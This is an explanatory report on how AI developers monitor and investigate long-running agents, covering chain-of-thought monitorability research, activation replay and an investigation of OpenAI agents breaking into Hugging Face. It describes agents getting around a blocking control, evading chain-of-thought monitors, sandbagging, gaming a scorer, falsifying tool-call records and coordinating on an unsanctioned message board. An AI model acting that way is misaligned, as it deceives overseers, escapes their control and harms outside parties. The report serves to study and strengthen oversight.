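OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A control blocked its first attempt, but the model kept trying. Each further step could look acceptable by itself, although together they were leading to something nobody would have approved. The model openly stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the control, so a monitor that read them would have had clear evidence.

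OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reads the entire trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the session if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, but it gave no figures. Because OpenAI had already studied these incidents, the test does not show how well the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

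Reviewing an agent's whole trajectory can still miss coordination between agents. Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss such coordination because it shows only at the level of the group. He also listed slow attempts that never look dramatic, agents using authorised tools for unintended purposes, and agents editing their own logs. Operators can prevent log editing by storing logs where the agent cannot write to them.

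Some products also make it hard to assemble a trajectory. OpenAI monitors Astra for outside customers while the agent works, and the monitor can pause or end a conversation. But some of OpenAI's APIs accept requests without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests and alert the customer, but it can't link them or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI also warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

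### The layered system of October 2026

By October, OpenAI had a more elaborate system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before a person responds: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the investigative agent can read transcripts from earlier in the run, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in isolation to examine evidence.

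The system also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless, so OpenAI can estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewing model finds two problems in the sample, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 40. Small samples make this estimate uncertain. If the probes missed 40 problems, the sample would contain none of them about 13% of the time. Internal Codex traffic and the largest training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

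In September, a model in training reached the live internet without authorisation. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The breach had already happened, but there was still time to stop the model from doing anything further.

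### What summaries leave out

Some trajectories are too long for a model to read in one pass. Software can split the record into pieces, have a model summarise each one, and then have it summarise the summaries if the result is still too long. A trajectory of 2 million tokens might become 40 pieces of 50,000 tokens. If each summary has 1,000 tokens, the monitor reads 40,000 tokens, or 2% of the original.

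A summary can be accurate and still hide a violation. Suppose that in the third piece of the log, a user asks for a sales report that must stay within the company. In the thirty-first piece, the agent uploads the report to a public website. The first summary might read "the user requested a sales report" and the second "the agent uploaded the finished report". Both are true, but they omit the restriction and the public destination, so a monitor that reads only the summaries can't detect the violation.

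The risk grows with each stage. In this example, the monitor needs two details, the restriction and the destination. If each stage has an independent 90% chance of keeping each detail, both survive one stage 81% of the time and two stages 66% of the time.

To reduce the loss, an operator can attach the user's original instructions to every piece and ask for specific facts, such as every refusal and every transfer of data. The operator should also keep the full text so an investigator can check it. A summary that mentions no violation is weak evidence that there was none.

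Agents also summarise their own earlier work to make room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If the summary omits a restriction, the agent continues without it, and a monitor that reads only the current window misses it too. Even without this problem, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the long-running model to remember them better. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now runs a check at the end of each turn and every time an agent summarises its work, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

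### The case for reading the chain of thought

Actions often don't show why an agent did something. A model that gives a wrong answer in a safety test may have made a mistake, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the written reasoning may differ. Reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, as it did in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of Sol's in the simulation with 54,218 tasks.

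*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a coauthor.

The argument is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model has to write down intermediate results as tokens when a calculation takes more steps than those layers can handle. The model reads these tokens back in later passes, and anyone with access to the text can read them too.

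OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well chain-of-thought monitoring works in practice, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The paper behind that study, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which means that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought may leave out most of that computation and still reveal that the agent is about to cheat.

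A monitorability test needs to establish the truth independently of the reasoning, and the researchers did this in three ways:

- In an intervention test, they change something in the prompt and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find evidence of the change in the agent's reasoning.
- In a process test, they set a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem. If the agent solves it, the monitor should find one of those methods in the reasoning.
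- In an outcome test, they use tasks where the result reveals the behaviour. For example, if an agent passes all the tests for a coding task that is impossible, it must have tampered with them.

A monitor's score is its detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% scores 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784.

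Unlike precision, this score doesn't depend on how often an agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare agents. It is less suited to choosing a monitor when reviewers can handle only a few alarms. A monitor with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would score 0.81, although it raises five times as many false alarms as the one above.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than monitors that read only actions and answers, and those that read everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that reasoned briefly, but the small model needed more computation.

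Asking the agent follow-up questions about its behaviour also helped, mainly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less. Results were poor in one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its judgment to please the user.

### When the reasoning omits what drove an answer

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

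A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a single change of answer after a hint may be chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore compare many runs. If an agent picks option C in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and 70 of 100 with it, the hint probably accounts for about 50 of the 70 answers, but nobody can tell which 50. If the monitor finds evidence of the hint's influence in only 10 runs, then in about 40 others either the reasoning omitted that influence or the monitor overlooked it.

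Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that the tasks in these tests are too easy. A model can use a hint within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. Planning complicated sabotage takes many steps, and a model that must write those steps down to carry them out will have more difficulty omitting them.

OpenAI's tests of Astra partly support this reply. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that it needed for a task. But the reply applies only to tasks that require written reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute suggested that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

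### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and compared agents at the same reasoning length, because shorter reasoning is itself harder to monitor.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
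| Actions and answers only | higher |
| Everything | lower at most lengths |

Nobody had told Astra to hide anything in these tests. It was harder to monitor mostly because it wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. In two environments, it was harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. In one of these, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

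Astra's better result for actions is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra acknowledged more openly in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, both models had instructions to leak confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid the figures less skilfully.

OpenAI also measured how well each model could follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. A model with this kind of control might make its reasoning look harmless. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had earlier treated the lack of this control as a safety advantage in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

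Any monitored signal can stop tracking behaviour under training pressure or in adversarial conditions. OpenAI tested adversarial conditions by instructing Astra to carry out a secret sabotage task alongside ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. But it almost never evaded a monitor that read the full trajectory and was set to catch as much as possible, regardless of false alarms. OpenAI's production system, which has to limit how often it alerts people, sometimes rated the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

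OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, OpenAI sometimes saw Astra try to avoid a monitor simply because it knew the monitor existed, which Sol had not done.

The cause is not fully clear. The December 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, though this finding was based on only two training runs. But Astra's control over its reasoning increased during this kind of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

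Astra's design has also drawn criticism. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, a network that passes its numbers through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing a token. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase in control. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

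In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some changes in architecture help models reason without writing, as does better text prediction in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

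Operators who monitor Astra should therefore be less reassured by innocent-looking reasoning than with earlier models, especially when the reasoning is short. OpenAI has committed not to let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave as intended, but it has not published the limit. It has released datasets and code from its evaluations so other developers can measure their own models.

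## Can the computation be reconstructed afterwards?

An operator who learns of a problem only after an agent has acted can still recover the lost activations by replay, because the weights and the full text determine them. A replay takes four steps:

1. While the agent works, the software stores every token that enters or leaves the model, the version of the weights, and the settings.
2. After an incident, an engineer loads the same weights into the same software.
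3. The program feeds the stored tokens through the model. It doesn't draw new ones, so the text can't take a different turn this time.
4. Hooks copy the activations that the investigators want, from one layer or from all of them.

Software usually stores each token in four bytes, while the residual stream of Qwen3-14B takes about 0.41 MB per token. A trajectory of a million tokens therefore takes 4 MB to store as tokens and 410 GB as residual stream activations. A GPU that handles 10,000 tokens a second would produce 40 KB of token data a second, about as much as its host's telemetry.

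Replaying the computation delays the answer and requires a second forward pass, which would take the same GPU about 100 seconds for a million tokens. Replaying everything could take as much computation as the original work, so an operator would probably replay only the trajectories that a monitor has flagged.

The record has to contain the exact input tokens, because software can often split the same displayed text into tokens in more than one way. It also needs the system prompt, the tool results, and every point at which the harness replaced old messages with a summary. The provider must keep old weights too, which take about 28 GB for each version of a 14-billion-parameter model.

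### Why a replay may not match exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. The bfloat16 format cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes such errors much smaller but does not remove them.

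The order of the additions depends on how the GPU divides a sum among its processors. Software often divides the sum differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's request can depend on how many other requests the GPU is handling. A new software version or another type of GPU can also change the order.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

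They fixed this with GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. But in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with their improved deterministic version.

Rounding affects a replay of stored tokens less than it affects a fresh run, because the text can't diverge. The activations still differ slightly, which could move a probe's score across the threshold if it was already close. Larger changes are possible in models that send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, because a tiny difference can change which blocks the token goes through.

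### What the original computations add

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs if it reads something other than the original activations. Four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, after a user had hinted at the answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers also ran each question without the hint, so they could check the monitor's predictions.

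The monitor was a small set of added weights that activated only after the exchange ended. It could use the keys and values the model had computed during the exchange but could not change them.

For convenience, the researchers used replay to obtain the computations they treated as original. On Qwen3-14B, they checked that monitors trained on replayed values did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones. But they kept the software versions and numerical precision fixed and processed one request at a time, so the check doesn't show how closely a replay would match a run on a busy server.

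They then changed the context in three ways and trained a separate monitor for each.

| What the monitor could use | AUROC, range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Exact replay | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the original gap in probability between the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |

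Exact replay had the highest average for every model, but it led the best altered version by at most 0.014, and for one model the lead was indistinguishable from zero. The lead was often larger when rewording the question changed whether the hint had mattered. The probability gap was much less reliable in those cases, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the others.

An investigator who has the conversation but not the exact system prompt may therefore still recover most of the information a monitor could have extracted. However, Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor on the same kind of context it was later applied to, so an existing probe might do worse on an inexact replay. The models also gave single-token answers without written reasoning, a much simpler case than a trajectory with hundreds of tool calls.

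### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

Investigators of real incidents have mostly worked from logs and telemetry. In May 1999, NASA gave control of the Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, a program that made its own plans and carried them out. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak and colleagues, 1999) reports that on the second day, telemetry showed the software had not switched off the main engine as planned, although the software otherwise seemed healthy.

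The team found the cause by late that afternoon. Two parts of the program ran in parallel and had to signal each other. One part checked whether a signal had arrived and, if not, began to wait for it. If the signal came in the brief moment between the check and the wait, the program missed it. Each part then waited forever for the other, which is called a deadlock.

Ron Garret, who had worked on the software, recalled in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that engineers could send commands to the program and examine its state while it was running on the spacecraft. This was invaluable for finding the fault. The deadlock itself probably also helped, because a deadlocked program stops and the evidence stays in memory.

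A replay on the ground might not have reproduced the deadlock. The same race between the two parts had occurred thousands of times in ground tests without a deadlock, because the outcome depended on tiny differences in timing. For a program like this, a record of the inputs determines the computation only if it also includes the order in which the parallel parts ran.

The telemetry also couldn't show whether the same mistake existed elsewhere in the code. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) reports that in 1997, two years before the flight, researchers had found an error of the same pattern in another part of the program by checking a simplified model of the code.

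### The Uber test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the vehicle's logs to work out how the software had classified her, and published the timeline in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

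| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | not moving, partly in the car's way |
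| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's way |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed hard braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms.

The NTSB published preliminary findings after about two months and its final report after 20. The timeline shows when the classification changed, but not which computations made the software classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the investigators traced partly to a design that did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

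Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. It told the NTSB that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and begun to brake about half a second later. A replay like this can test the software's first decision, but it becomes less accurate once that decision differs from the original one, because the car would have recorded different sensor data after braking. The result also came from the company under investigation.

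### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program through one specified flaw. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, and staff found the first evidence linking it to the break-in the next day.

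The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

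The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 trajectories with the agents' full written reasoning. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were five million tokens, one person would need about 325,000 hours to read them all, or more than 150 working years.

The agents' written reasoning was essential for working out their motive. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the program to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which fits the quoted reasoning less well.

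The investigators could not replay the agents' computation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, but it meant outsiders could examine only the text.

### Missing activity and missing times

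At first, the investigators did not know how much of the incident their data covered. By their second visit, they had about 285 trajectories, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set's coverage, they took messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the set held only about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

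OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 trajectories, found through a simple search for agents that used the board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely agent. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They could run this test because the board and the trajectories were separate records of the same events. With only one of them, the investigators would have been much less likely to notice the gaps.

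Some evidence of the agents' activity was lost when their working environments reset. Other evidence was lost on 6 July when, after a security problem, OpenAI replaced the software service that agents had been using to leave each other messages, which erased all the earlier ones. To preserve such evidence, an operator has to copy a system's contents before repairing it.

The trajectories also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct within the available time and computing power. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:10, with 20 log entries between them, they would place the tenth entry at about 14:05. This estimate would be several minutes off if a single command had taken most of the ten minutes.

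In a test on about 139,000 known times, the method's median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of its estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours. The test over-represented stretches where agents had seen the time often, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

A few minutes can matter when hundreds of agents copy each other. The investigators found at least three agents that seemed to have made one important discovery before the agent whose version spread, but they couldn't rule out a timestamp error. A harness that timestamps every action from one shared clock would avoid this problem.

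### Records that the agents altered

In at least 96 trajectories, about 7%, the agents deliberately falsified tool calls, so the record did not match what had happened. The falsifications were meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and the agents seldom wrote about deceiving people. All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. But their search missed at least one known case, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

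The falsification took place before the result of a command reached the recorder, so the software stored the false result unchanged. Agents also often edited log files within their reach, but this did not affect the trajectories, which OpenAI recorded separately.

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 trajectories, unless the graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

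An operator can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash chain, which stores a short fingerprint with each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function that practically never gives two different inputs the same result. Changing entry 500 would change its fingerprint and every later one. The log's owner sends the latest fingerprint to a separate machine at short intervals. Someone who took over the log could recalculate the whole chain, but it would no longer match the copies on the other machine.

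A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. To catch false entries, an operator needs a second record of the same action from a place the agent doesn't control. For example, if an agent's log shows no downloads, a network log may show one. To hide the download, the agent would have to falsify both records consistently.

The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they consider significant changes unlikely. However, they had no trajectories from the days after 13 July, so they couldn't check that period.

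### An AI model as the analyst

Because there was so much data, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, for most of the analysis. It searched every trajectory for particular kinds of behaviour, classified the messages, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, the model could process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the hypothetical 6.5 billion tokens in about 16 minutes.

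Wijk and colleagues warn that they often had to trust this analysis without being able to check it. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear it was malicious.

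About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used for the analysis. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. For example, they found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but they relied on the model's searches to find it. Using a model from another company, or comparing several models' results on the same trajectories, would have reduced the risk of an undetected lie.

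Even with nearly all the trajectories, the investigators could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not explain why the agents worried that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning.

### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

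The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

OpenAI's own report gives readers even less to check. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises it for containing essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning. Without them, readers can't judge for themselves whether the agents were looking for solutions or for information about the scorer.

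### Would a monitor have caught it earlier?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it now runs would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Running a monitor on the stored trajectories can show that the monitor would have raised an alarm, but not how many false alarms it would have raised on everything else that week. Before OpenAI published its report, Küsters similarly argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one trajectory is different from raising useful alarms across millions.

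For an earlier alarm to help, OpenAI would also have had to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents set up the main message board the following evening.
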